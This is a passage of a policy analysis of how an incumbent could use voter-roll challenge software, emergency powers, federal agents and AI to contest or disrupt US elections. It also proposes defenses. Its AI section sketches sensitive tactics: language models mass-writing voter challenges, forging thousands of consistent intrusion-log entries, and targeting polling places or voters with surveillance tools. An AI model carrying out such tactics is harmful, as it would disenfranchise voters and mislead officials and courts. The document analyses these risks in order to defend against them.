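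In Georgia, when someone challenges a person's right to vote in an election, the local board must immediately decide whether there is probable cause. This means more than a suspicion but less than a certainty, according to guidance from the ACLU of Georgia (2024). If the board finds probable cause, the voter may have to prove their eligibility before their ballot counts. Under S.B. 189, a 2024 law, sufficient evidence that a voter has died or is registered in another jurisdiction is probable cause. Opponents sued that October, arguing in a complaint published by Democracy Docket (2024) that the law takes away the boards' discretion.

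The NVRA limits what a board can do if it accepts a challenge. Demos (2024), a think tank critical of mass challenges, explains that a state may not remove someone for moving away unless the voter confirms the move in writing, or ignores a mailed notice and then does not vote in two federal general elections. A Georgian who ignored a notice in early 2027 and stopped voting would stay on the roll until after the November 2030 election.

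Demos also reads the NVRA's ban on systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election as covering removals that begin with a mass challenge. A board that approved thousands of challenges one at a time could argue that each was an individual decision. The ban does not cover removals for death, so a challenge based on obituaries could succeed close to an election.

### EagleAI, ELLY and Psephos

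Rick Richards, a retired doctor from Georgia, and his son John built EagleAI, the best-known software for mass challenges. It appeared in 2023 with backing from Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer who had helped Trump contest his 2020 defeat, and her activist group, the Election Integrity Network. Its backers hoped it would replace the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), through which states compare voter rolls, after nine Republican-led states left ERIC.

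The investigative group Documented obtained recordings of Richards's demonstrations, and 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls* describes his presentations to a Georgia county. EagleAI works like this:

1. It gathers voter rolls, voting histories, property and business records, the Postal Service's change-of-address data, obituaries and felony records.
2. It compares names on the roll with names in the other files. It has no Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers or full birth dates to confirm a match.
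3. It flags people who seem to have died, moved or registered at a nonresidential address. The user decides whom to challenge.
4. It fills in a challenge form for each person and attaches supporting material.
5. It can hold the forms until ten days before the election board's next meeting, then deliver them all at once. Where the law requires a local challenger, a volunteer in the county files them.

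In 2025, EagleAI developed into two products: ELLY (short for The Elector List), for counties and activists, and Psephos, for state governments. Psephos compares names, birth dates and partial Social Security numbers to find people registered in more than one place, according to Campaign Legal Center's *ELLY and Psephos* (2026). Psephos's makers also claim it can use federal citizenship data, which could add SAVE's mistaken flags to its own.

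Richards now advises activists to take ELLY's lists to friendly officials with "some coffee and donuts" and to file formal challenges only if the officials do nothing. This could make mistakes harder to catch, because a voter has no right to a hearing about a list that officials received informally.

Little or nothing in EagleAI appears to be AI, and its makers pronounce the name "Eagle Eye". The Brennan Center describes it as a database that performs "simple list matching", and all five steps could run on fixed rules. Some people have nonetheless described EagleAI or ELLY as AI, including the businessman Patrick Byrne, who praised ELLY for using AI to clean up voter rolls. Richards presents his software as a source of data, telling the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that ELLY "surfaces discrepancies" and election officials decide what to do about them.

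### Why shared names cause false matches

Suppose N people share a first and last name, and each is equally likely to have been born on any of D dates. They form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in D chance of sharing a birth date. The expected number of coincidental matches is therefore:

N × (N − 1) ÷ (2 × D)

For 1,000 people born over 50 years, D is 18,250 and the answer is about 27 pairs. Doubling the number of people to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to about 110. The number of pairs also depends heavily on which details the software can compare.

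| Details that match | Possible values (D) | Expected false matches among 1,000 people with one name |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1 | 499,500 |
| Name and birth year | 50 | 9,990 |
| Name and full birth date | 18,250 | 27 |
| Name, full birth date and last four digits of Social Security number | 182.5 million | 0.003 |

Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations* counted 4,333 first-and-last-name combinations that at least 1,000 voters share. Those names alone are estimated to produce more than 115,000 pairs of different people with the same name and birth date. The real number is probably higher, because parents tend to favor the same names in any given year.

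Change-of-address records include a person's old address, so shared names cause fewer problems with them. A bigger risk is wrongly concluding from a record that a voter has moved away. Gamaliel Turner, a Georgia voter, had his mail forwarded to California while he worked a temporary job there, and activists challenged his eligibility before the 2021 Senate runoff. Someone who moves out of a shared apartment and mistakenly marks the form as a household move can make every roommate look like a former resident.

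### The Crosscheck study

Kansas ran a program called Crosscheck to find people registered in more than one state. It flagged two registrations if they had the same first name, last name and birth date. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed study, examined the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of them, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number, which showed whether the two registrations probably belonged to one person. The researchers then checked which registrations people had used to vote.

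| Iowa pairs, 2012 | Last four digits match | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Votes cast under both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Vote cast only under the older registration | 2,542 | 1,678 |

About three-quarters of the pairs were one person registered twice, so Crosscheck was reasonably good at finding duplicate registrations. But only seven of those people appeared to have voted twice. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. However, 2,542 people had cast their only vote under the older registration, which can happen when someone moves away and later returns. Following this advice would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented.

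A state that relied only on names and birth dates could also have cancelled up to 3,154 registrations that belonged to different people who had used them to vote. That would raise the ratio to about 800 to 1.

These figures come from one state's list and only from records with known digits, so the national ratio could differ. But even if double voting were ten times as common as in this sample, cancelling the older registration would impede about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented. Goel and colleagues also estimated that at most one in 4,000 votes nationally in 2012 was a double vote, and that clerical errors could explain nearly all of these apparent double votes.

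Kansas suspended Crosscheck indefinitely in 2019 as part of a legal settlement, according to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023). Psephos compares the same kinds of details as Crosscheck. It could avoid many false matches where states supply the Social Security digits, but Crosscheck lacked those digits for at least one record in 65 percent of the Iowa pairs.

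### What happened to the challenges

Georgia's county boards have rejected nearly all the mass challenges they received. Cobb County dismissed 99.84 percent of EagleAI-based challenges in 2024, citing data errors, according to American Oversight's *Watchdog Sues DOJ for Records*. One resident had challenged 2,472 voters there, and dismissing 99.84 percent of those challenges would leave about four. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that four metro Atlanta counties rejected more than 45,000 challenges between July and September that year and agreed to remove fewer than 50 voters.

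In 2024, the Republican chairman in Bibb County, Georgia, used an EagleAI list to challenge 792 voters, the news site The Current reported. The list included 159 Mercer University students registered at the one address that all campus buildings share. It also included 585 people flagged as registered in two places, but the state already listed at least 551 of them as inactive. The software may have been right that many of them had moved, but it gave officials little new information.

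Some mass challenges have harmed voters. In 2023 the clerk of Waterford Township, Michigan, cancelled the registrations of more than 1,000 people whom one resident had challenged, including an active-duty military officer. Most got their registrations back after national press coverage, according to Protect Democracy's *Unraveling the rise of mass voter challenges* (2024). Joseph Riggs, a homeless man in Forsyth County, Georgia, lost his registration after a mass challenge and could not register again in time for the 2022 Senate election.

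ELLY has made similar mistakes. Anne Dover, the elections director in Cherokee County, Georgia, compared it with official records in 2026 and wrote that its voting history data was "consistently incorrect". ELLY suggested that her husband might have voted twice and that a board member's living wife might be dead. It also labeled apartments commercial property and some homes "night clubs / cocktail lounges".

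Staff of Georgia's State Election Board promoted ELLY anyway. In June, an investigator for the board sent Chatham County a list of about 220 registrations with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL" (Groves, *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms*, 2026). One board member proposed a trial in five to ten counties and a link to ELLY on the board's website. The chairman, John Fervier, blocked the link because the board had heard only one side (Democracy Docket, *Georgia election board hears pitch from anti-voting activist*, 2026).

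After the midterms, Max Clavijo, a Republican on Forsyth County's election board, used ELLY to question the eligibility of 69 voters. He listed four as dead, but *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* (Clark, Blau and Harris, 2026) established that all four were alive. Another 38 were on the list because they had registered under a first initial. According to *Republican official's fraud hunt unravels as 'dead' voters all turn up alive* (Raw Story, 2026), Clavijo acknowledged in his cover letter that no human had checked the data. The board rejected his request.

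There is no proof that federal agencies use ELLY. Jerome Corsi, a conservative activist, said on a podcast in October 2026 that the Justice Department and Homeland Security were using it. Richards, also a guest, did not contradict him. Richards had shown EagleAI to Justice Department officials in 2025, and Trump adviser Kurt Olsen attended a meeting in February 2026 that included a demonstration of ELLY. American Oversight sued the Justice Department for its records on October 29.

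### The case for the software

Supporters point out that voter rolls contain errors. Richards said he had found 1.4 million typos in about 8 million Georgia records. Groves notes that officials themselves find misspelled names, wrong birth years and voters registered at post office boxes. Richards argues that county boards rejected challenges without seriously considering them. He acknowledges that his tools produce false positives, and has said that access to birth dates and official felony records would make the tools more accurate.

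Mike Coan, then executive director of Georgia's State Election Board, investigated eight counties in 2024 and reported a "systematic denial" of challenges, especially large batches. He praised the challengers for providing "a free public service" with better technology than election offices had, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Republicans challenge more than 63K Georgia voters, but few removed from rolls*. Saira Draper, a Democratic state representative, replied that county offices had reviewed EagleAI and found it worse than their own programs.

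Coan has a point about the rejection rates. A board that dismisses a whole list may also dismiss some accurate entries, so Cobb County's 99.84 percent rejection rate may overstate the share of entries that were wrong. The checks in Cherokee, Bibb and Forsyth counties are better evidence because people compared individual entries with official records or found the voters. None of those checks used a random sample, so ELLY's overall error rate is unknown. But Draper's claim about technology is convincing, since Georgia's officials can use Social Security death records through ERIC, while EagleAI relies on online obituaries.

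### Filing is cheap and answering is not

The Bibb County chairman got his spreadsheet of voters from someone he would not identify, and he only had to put his name on it. Board members then researched the voters and held a hearing that lasted more than an hour.

How much staff time the county spends depends on whether the board can reject a list as a whole. The table gives hypothetical times for a list as long as the one in Cobb County, assuming that writing an individual case by hand takes 30 minutes and that a county employee needs 10 minutes to check it.

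| How someone challenges 2,472 voters | Challenger's time | County's time |
|---|---|---|
| One spreadsheet, which the board rejects as a whole | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| A separate case for each voter, written by hand | 1,236 hours | 412 hours |
| A separate case for each voter, written by a language model | 5 hours | 412 hours |

Without AI, a challenger who wants the board to consider every voter individually has to do more work than the county. A language model could read each obituary or property record, write a different explanation for each voter and adapt it to local law. At a hypothetical 10 cents per voter, processing the whole list would cost about $250. The county's 412 hours are about ten weeks of full-time work for one employee.

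Before the 2024 election, the Brennan Center predicted that AI would speed up mass challenges and give them a "patina of faux legitimacy". This remains a forecast, because the EagleAI and ELLY challenges described here relied on ordinary record matching. The appearance of legitimacy could matter more than the speed, because EagleAI already produces forms quickly but boards find them easy to dismiss.

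An incumbent's allies would still need a local voter to sign the challenges. But Georgia doesn't limit how many challenges a voter can file, so 159 willing voters, one in each county, could challenge everyone on the state's rolls.

### Limits, evidence rules and official software

A cap on the number of people one voter can challenge would be the simplest defense, because officials could enforce it without reading the evidence. Georgia's legislature would have to change the law to allow a cap. The state already requires election boards to reject anonymous and out-of-county challenges. Boards also cannot hear challenges filed within 45 days of an election until after the results are certified, according to All Voting is Local's *Georgia Limits on Voter Eligibility Challenges* (2024).

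Some counties and states refuse EagleAI's forms because the challenger has no personal knowledge of the voter. One Georgia county's board will not remove anyone because of a typo or a simple list match, and the Brennan Center wants all counties in the state to do the same. Against challenges written with AI, the most useful rules would require something a language model can't supply, such as a matching full birth date or a sworn statement from someone who knows the voter. Requiring only a detailed explanation would be much less useful.

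Officials could also automate their replies. They have birth dates and license numbers that challengers lack, so fairly simple software could find many false matches. If the software cut the average check from ten minutes to one, 2,472 cases would take 41 hours instead of 412. Staff would still have to send any required notices, hold hearings and review difficult cases.

Columbia County, Georgia, considered using EagleAI to research challenges but never did. Checking EagleAI's lists against EagleAI's own data would repeat the same mistakes. In 2023, Richards told activists that continuing to file challenges "keeps the heat up" on counties, which might then pay for his software to handle the challenges.

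### How failed challenges can support a claim of fraud

The 45,000 challenges that metro Atlanta boards rejected in 2024 were almost four times Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia. An incumbent who lost the state by a similar margin could claim that officials had ignored evidence against enough voters to change the result. Coan's report of a "systematic denial" would make the claim sound official. The 45-day rule protects voters from last-minute removals, but it could also leave thousands of late challenges unresolved when the state certifies the results.

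If an incumbent repeated Trump's 2021 claim about dead voters in Georgia, software such as ELLY could supply thousands of names, each with an obituary attached. Reporters and officials would have to check them one by one. A recount could not settle the dispute, because it does not check who was eligible to vote.

Jefferson Griffin, a Republican, used a similar method after losing a 2024 race for the North Carolina Supreme Court by 734 votes. WFAE (2025) reported that his campaign hired a consultant to search for voters whose records seemed to lack a driver's license number or the last four digits of a Social Security number, then matched them with people who had voted early or by mail. The state elections board replied that many of these voters were properly registered. Griffin did not concede until May 2025, six months after the election.

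A presidential dispute could not last that long, because of the 36-day deadline for certificates of ascertainment. An incumbent might therefore benefit from a list that merely kept officials and judges busy until then. Richards said in October 2026 that his system tracks absentee ballots from when voters request them and in-person votes from the day voters cast them. A campaign with that information could prepare its list while people were still voting.

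Checking 45,000 names at ten minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or a week's work for almost 190 full-time employees. County offices would need a lot of extra staff or reliable software of their own to finish before certification.

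## Emergency powers, troops and federal agents around elections

An incumbent who could not persuade local officials to reject voters or withhold a result might declare an emergency, or send troops and federal agents. No emergency law gives a president power over elections, and stationing troops at a polling place is a federal crime. Some of President Trump's allies wanted an emergency order before the 2026 midterms, and his administration gave mixed answers about whether agents would be at the polls. Trump issued no such order, and *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (Wang and Parks, 2026) reported no major disruptions from federal interference. A future incumbent would have the best chance with an unlawful order issued a few days before a vote, because it could do damage before the courts stopped it.

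### Laws that protect the polls

Federal law sets the same Tuesday in November for electing representatives (2 U.S.C. 7) and presidential electors (3 U.S.C. 1). Only Congress can change the date (America 2.0, *Election 2026*, 2026). If a president announced a postponement, county officials would still be legally required to open the polls.

A law from 1865, now 18 U.S.C. 592, makes it a crime for anyone in the civil or military service of the United States to bring or keep "troops or armed men" at a place where an election is held. It covers armed immigration officers and FBI agents as well as soldiers. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a ban on holding federal office. The only exception is for force needed "to repel armed enemies of the United States". Hackers in another country would not meet that description on any ordinary reading.

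The wording does not specify how far from the door armed agents must stay, or whether a warehouse where officials count ballots after the polls close is a place where an election is held. It also does not cover unarmed federal employees.

A companion law, 18 U.S.C. 593, applies to members of the armed forces wherever they are. They may not set voters' qualifications, impose their own election rules, stop a qualified person from voting or interfere with an election officer's work. Soldiers who carried off a county's scanners during voting would probably break this law even if they never entered a polling place.

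Anyone who intimidates voters in a federal election can go to prison for up to a year under 18 U.S.C. 594, or for up to five years under the National Voter Registration Act if they acted knowingly and willfully. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act allows civil suits to stop intimidation, though the Ninth Circuit's Election Day ruling in 2026 exempted the federal government.

The criminal laws are also hard to enforce against an incumbent's own staff. The Justice Department would have to prosecute, and the president could pardon the offenders. The Supreme Court's 2024 immunity ruling might protect a president who gave the order, but it does not protect the people who carried it out. If they were not pardoned, the next administration could charge them, normally within five years of the offense.

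### Powers a president might stretch

| Law | Trigger | What it permits | Who can stop its misuse | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency | Use of powers in other statutes, which the president must name | Courts, or Congress by a resolution the president can veto | Days in court, weeks in Congress |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | Blocking property and deals in which foreigners have an interest | Courts | Days for a temporary order, about a year for the 2025 tariffs |
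| Communications Act, section 706 | For radio, a national emergency. For wires, war or a threat of war | Closing or taking over communications facilities | Courts | Largely untested |
| Insurrection Act | A state's request, or serious obstruction of federal law | Using troops to enforce the law | Courts, though they disagree on how far to defer | Uncertain |
| 10 U.S.C. 12406 | Invasion, rebellion, or inability to execute the laws with "regular forces" | Calling a state's National Guard into federal service | Courts | Five days in Chicago |

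The National Emergencies Act does not itself give a president any powers. Election-law expert Rick Hasen, quoted in Cohen (2026), *Could Trump take over voting by declaring a ‘national emergency’?*, said that among the statutes on emergencies, "none prescribe any powers to the president over elections". Some backers of an election emergency claim that a president need not name a statute at all. Bower and Roberts (2026), in *In Case of Emergency*, answer that Congress passed the act to restrain presidents, not to expand their powers.

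Congress is too slow to be much help just before an election. Under the act's expedited procedure, a committee can take 15 days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the chamber then has three more days to vote. The president can veto the resolution.

Activists have cited IEEPA more often than any other statute. The United States has had a declared emergency over foreign election interference since 2018, when Trump used IEEPA to authorize sanctions on people and governments that interfere. That order lets the government freeze a foreign hacker's bank account, but it gives the government no power over a county's ballots. Bower and Roberts explain that IEEPA excludes personal communications that transfer nothing of value, which they take to include mail ballots. It also applies to property only if a foreigner has an interest in it, which rules out all the companies that dominate the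 US voting-machine market.

An administration might instead point to foreign parts in the machines. Trump's August 2026 order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), declared an emergency over the electricity grid under IEEPA and other authorities. According to Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (2026), the order lets the energy secretary prohibit deals with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk. A similar order could stop counties from buying foreign election equipment. But it would be a poor basis for seizing machines they already own, because a foreign company normally has no remaining interest in a chip it has sold.

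In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices reasoned that Congress must use clear language to delegate a power of major economic or political importance, which would presumably include power over elections. But the government had already collected the disputed tariffs for about a year. While importers can get refunds, a voter who goes home because a voting machine is missing may have no remedy.

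The president's emergency powers over communications date from 1934 and 1942, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover the internet. The stronger power, which covers wire communications, requires a state or threat of war. That condition is realistic, since the United States was at war with Iran in March 2026. If a president used this power to disconnect election offices, online poll books and results pages would be interrupted, but voters could still mark paper ballots and election workers could still scan them.

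Instead of relying on a statute, a president could claim a duty as commander in chief to protect elections from foreign attack. President Harry Truman made a similar claim when he seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. The argument would be weaker still for elections, which the Constitution assigns to the states and Congress. The administration could more easily defend its factual claims, because courts have not settled whether a president must prove that a declared emergency exists.

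### Troops and the National Guard

The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops inside the country. A state's legislature or governor can ask for troops to suppress an insurrection. Without a request, a president may send them when rebellion or "unlawful obstructions" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state fails to protect people's constitutional rights from violence. President Dwight Eisenhower used the act in 1957 to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, against the governor's wishes.

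The act also covers any conspiracy that "opposes or obstructs" federal law. An incumbent could use those words against election officials by claiming that they were conspiring to count illegal votes. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue that the act's drafting history substantially limits the president. Government lawyers would probably cite an 1827 Supreme Court decision that left the president to decide whether an emergency justified calling out the militia. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that a court must examine the statute's history before deciding how far to defer to the president.

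Invoking the Insurrection Act should not allow the president to send soldiers to polling places. The act overrides the Posse Comitatus Act, the general ban on using the military to enforce civilian law, because that ban allows for exceptions in other statutes. Section 592, which bans troops at polling places, has an exception only for repelling armed enemies. The administration could argue that the Insurrection Act overrides Section 592 too, but a law written specifically for elections would normally prevail over a general one.

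Trump used a different law, 10 U.S.C. 12406, to send the National Guard to Los Angeles and Chicago in 2025. On October 4 he called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and federalized Texas troops followed. The government told the Supreme Court that attacks on federal personnel and property around Chicago had badly hampered immigration enforcement, leaving the president "unable with the regular forces" to execute the law.

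A judge blocked the deployment on October 9, and the Supreme Court left that order in place on December 23 in *Trump v. Illinois*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The dispute was over the meaning of "regular forces", which the government took to be civilian officers such as immigration agents. The majority thought the phrase "likely refers to the regular forces of the United States military", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). On that reading, a president must first have legal authority to use the regular military for the task, and the government had not shown any.

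The ruling removes an easy way to federalize the Guard, but it makes the Insurrection Act more attractive because that act provides the authority the president otherwise lacks. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome, warned that the majority's reading could lead presidents to use the regular military more.

In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the Los Angeles deployment was probably illegal too. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomed its findings that courts can review such orders with only limited deference and that "rebellion" has a narrow meaning. But the decision came 16 months after the troops arrived. A trial judge had ruled against the deployment within a week, but the same appeals court let it continue. An incumbent who wanted troops on the streets for a single day could therefore have them there even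 if the courts later ruled against the deployment.

Guard members under a governor's command are not in federal service, so section 592 does not cover them. States have used them as poll workers in civilian clothes and to help with cybersecurity. A governor allied with the incumbent president could misuse them, though state law and the rules on voter intimidation would still apply.

McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, proposes replacing the current patchwork of authorities with a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. The statute would help most if it also required courts to rule within days, because a deployment timed for an election needs to last only until the polls close.

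### The draft emergency order

A network of activists spent more than a year promoting a 17-page draft order that would have used an emergency to rewrite election rules. One of them, Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer who has known Trump since school, said he had emailed it to the president. The version he released, dated April 12, 2025, would have made voters register again in person and prove their citizenship. It would have limited mail ballots mainly to people with a medical, travel or legal reason, required workers to count every ballot by hand in public, and opened federal databases to private citizens who wanted to challenge voters' eligibility.

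Democracy Docket's *Read a draft of the emergency executive order* found that the draft cited a section of the 2018 order that does not exist. Herman (2026), writing for the liberal Center for American Progress in *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference*, saw no constitutional basis for any such order.

It is unclear how seriously the White House took the draft executive order. Trump said in February 2026 that he was not considering it (Landers, 2026, *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order to seize control*). ABC News' sources said he had reviewed versions of it, according to a summary in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Pro-Trump attorneys push executive order that would give Trump sweeping power*. Two officials who work on election integrity, Kurt Olsen at the White House and Heather Honey at Homeland Security, attended a meeting where activists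 urged Trump to declare an emergency. When a radio host suggested declaring one in August, Trump answered that "stranger things have happened". He had also said in January that he regretted not having voting machines seized after the 2020 election.

The activists gave foreign interference as their reason, accusing China, Venezuela and Serbia, among others. The administration could have made a more respectable case by citing real flaws in voting equipment, some of which researchers have documented. Such flaws would justify faster repairs or more audits, but they would not give a president authority over the count.

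### Agents and monitors in 2026

The administration said in early October that it had no plans to send Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers to the polls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration says it has no plans for ICE officers at polls* (2026). But Shur (2026) explained in *What to expect at the polling place amid uncertainty over federal agents* that federal officials had sent conflicting signals, and Fifield and Elkind found that the administration never explicitly ruled out sending officers.

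Federal agents appeared at some polling places during early voting. Terpstra (2026), in *Federal agents are ending up at polling places*, reviewed the incidents and found that the agents had come for reasons unrelated to the election, with no deliberate attempt to interfere with voting. A nervous voter could not easily have known that, so an incumbent might get some of the effect of a deployment from ordinary operations and a refusal to give clear assurances.

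The Justice Department has sent monitors to elections for decades to check that officials follow civil rights laws. For the midterms it planned to send 1,000, more than triple the number in 2022, and to cover all 50 states for the first time. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, called this routine. Two former department lawyers disagreed in *Inside DOJ’s Election Monitoring Program, Past and Present* (Justice Connection, 2026), because the department now described monitoring as a way to find voter fraud.

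Some of the monitors were to come from the Bureau of Prisons, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued on October 16, according to *NAACP et al v. Blanche et al* (Tolle, 2026). The group argued that using federal agents as monitors would intimidate voters (Knutson, 2026, *NAACP asks court to block DOJ from deploying federal agents*).

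At a hearing the day before the election, the department abruptly said it would have "no problem" with a ban on law enforcement agents (Knutson, 2026, *In about-face, DOJ says it has 'no problem' with block*). Judge Reggie Walton decided that a ban was unnecessary but ordered the department to keep its word. Monitors had to be administrative or clerical staff, without guns, uniforms, agency insignia or the power to make arrests. Walton also demanded details of how the department had checked this (Hutzler, 2026, *Judge won't bar DOJ from deploying law enforcement to voting sites*). The department had until 7 a.m. on Election Day to confirm that none of the monitors could make arrests.

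Eric Neff, who leads the department's Voting Section, said in a sworn statement that nothing prohibited using law enforcement officers as monitors, but that the department had chosen to exclude certain officers. *Court Limits DOJ Poll Monitors After Civil Rights Challenge* (McMorris, 2026) reports that civil rights groups claimed victory. They got most of what they wanted in practice, but Walton's order was based on the department's concession and did not decide whether armed monitors would be legal. A future administration could refuse the same concession.

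### A declared cyberattack four days before a vote

Suppose that on Friday, November 3, 2028, four days before Election Day, the president announces that a foreign government has hacked voting machines in three close states. The president declares an emergency and issues the first four orders in the table at once, then issues the fifth on election night.

| Order | Who must carry it out | Where it could be stopped |
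|---|---|---|
| States must postpone the vote or stop using their machines | Governors, secretaries of state and county offices | They refuse, or a state court orders them to follow state law |
| Agents must collect machines for examination | FBI or Homeland Security agents | Agency lawyers object, a judge denies a warrant or blocks the seizure, or counties vote on paper |
| Telecom companies must disconnect election offices | Federal regulators and company engineers | The companies refuse or sue, and poll workers switch to paper poll books |
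| Troops must protect polling places | The defense secretary, commanders and soldiers | Officers refuse an order that section 592 makes criminal, or a judge blocks it |
| Agents must take the ballots as evidence | FBI or Homeland Security agents | The polls have closed, so only a refusal or a fast court order could help |

On Friday, the president needs officials to support the claim. The 2018 order gives intelligence agencies 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference, which suggests that a careful assessment takes weeks. Justice Department lawyers normally review an executive order before a president signs it. In 2020, people in similar posts helped stop the draft order on seizing voting machines. A president who had replaced such officials could get the necessary support in an afternoon.

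The order to the states is the easiest to defeat, because a state can ignore it. Most of the country could carry on as planned, and well over half of voters in 2024 had cast their ballots before Election Day. The president would have more success with friendly governors, who could use the emergency as an excuse to extend voting under the ECRA's "extraordinary and catastrophic" exception, if state law already allowed it. Bower and Roberts worry that officials in Republican-led states might use an emergency order as a pretext to break their own election laws.

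Over the weekend, states and voting groups would ask judges to block the other orders. The 2026 cases suggest they could get a ruling in time. Judge Thompson issued her order against threatening election officials on a Friday, four days before the vote (Cameron, 2026, *Trump DOJ blocked nationwide from threatening election officials*). But the Ninth Circuit's reversals over that order show that an early win may not last until the polls close. The judge in the Chicago case ruled five days after Trump called up the Guard, which would be a day too late here.

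Sending troops would require the longest chain of people to cooperate. The defense secretary would pass the order to commanders, who would have to find units, move them to hundreds of addresses and accept the risk of prison. Soldiers and their lawyers would weigh that risk, unlike automated forces.

Collecting machines would be much easier, because a president would not need to seize them nationwide. A few dozen willing agents could enter Maricopa County's warehouse on the Monday night before the election and disrupt voting in the county where most Arizonans live. The FBI's search in Fulton County shows that agents will take election records when they have a warrant. To get the machines back, the county would have to learn what had happened and find a judge, and the agents would have to obey the ruling.

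Voting could continue without the machines if the county had enough printed ballots. Places where every voter normally uses a touchscreen device would have the most trouble. A judge could keep the polls open later to make up for delays, but federal law requires anyone who votes in the extra hours to use a provisional ballot. Officials must keep those ballots separate, which would make them easy to challenge later.

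The emergency would therefore probably not stop the election, but it could leave the results in a few counties open to dispute, especially if agents took the ballots before anyone could count them by hand. The best protections are spare paper ballots, lawyers with draft motions ready, and detailed custody records, all of which counties can arrange beforehand. A county could also scan its ballots and store copies of the images elsewhere, though images are weaker evidence than the paper ballots.

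### What AI could add

AI could help an incumbent choose where to send a small force. The country has roughly 95,000 polling places, so even 1,000 monitors, the record number, could watch only about one in a hundred at a time. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 agents, in teams of four, to 250 polling places in an evenly divided state. If each place expects 1,000 voters and the sight of agents drives away 4 percent of them, 10,000 voters would be driven away in total.

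| Where the agents go | Opposition votes lost | Incumbent's votes lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places chosen at random | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| Places that favor the opposition 80 to 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

A net loss of 6,000 votes would be more than half of Biden's 2020 margin in Arizona. The 4 percent is an assumption, and agents might frighten more people than that or anger voters into turning out. The incumbent would not need AI to pick the 250 places, because states publish results by precinct and anyone can sort them in a spreadsheet.

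Surveillance software matters more for singling out individuals, and immigration officers already use some of it. The news site 404 Media has reported on Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers use to scan a person's face and search government records, and on ELITE, a Palantir program that maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each is to live at a given address. Both are law enforcement tools, and there is no public evidence that agents used either one to find or deter voters in 2026.

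An incumbent could adapt such tools fairly easily. An agency could combine them with voter rolls to find registered voters who live with someone facing deportation, then schedule arrests in those neighborhoods during early voting. Each arrest might be lawful by itself, and federal agents would not need to stand at a polling place. AI systems could also monitor social media, traffic cameras and police radio and direct a few teams from place to place. These uses are possible with current technology but remain hypothetical.

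Fabricated evidence could support the claim of an emergency. A fake server log may be more useful than a fake video, because it is only text and few people can judge whether it is real. A language model could write thousands of consistent entries that appear to show a foreign intruder, plus a technical report explaining them. Independent experts would want to check the log against the original machine, but federal agents might be holding it.

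However, a forgery would not create any new legal power, since IEEPA does not cover county ballots even if the attack was real. It would mainly help win over hesitant officials, governors and judges. Courts usually want a named person to vouch for such evidence under oath, so an incumbent with a convincing AI-made log would still need an official willing to risk a perjury charge. When the Justice Department described its monitors to Walton, he accepted sworn statements but warned that there would be "hell to pay" if they were false.

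Exploiting a genuine but minor incident would be safer for the president than fabricating one. The president could describe a single failed hacking attempt accurately and then exaggerate what it meant. Election officials could answer quickly only if they had their own logs and outside experts had already seen those logs.

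## AI persuasion and fabricated evidence in an incumbent's hands

An incumbent can use AI to win votes before an election or, after losing, to convince people that the result was wrong. In experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot changed political opinions more than advertising usually does, but far fewer people changed their vote, and most of the effect faded within a month. There is much less evidence about using AI after a loss, but this use may be more dangerous because the incumbent would have official channels that a challenger lacks and would need to persuade fewer people.

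### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points toward that position, compared with people who had no such conversation.

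The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, but the most persuasive setups were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system using every effective technique would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate. Extra training for persuasion made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An incumbent or a challenger could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

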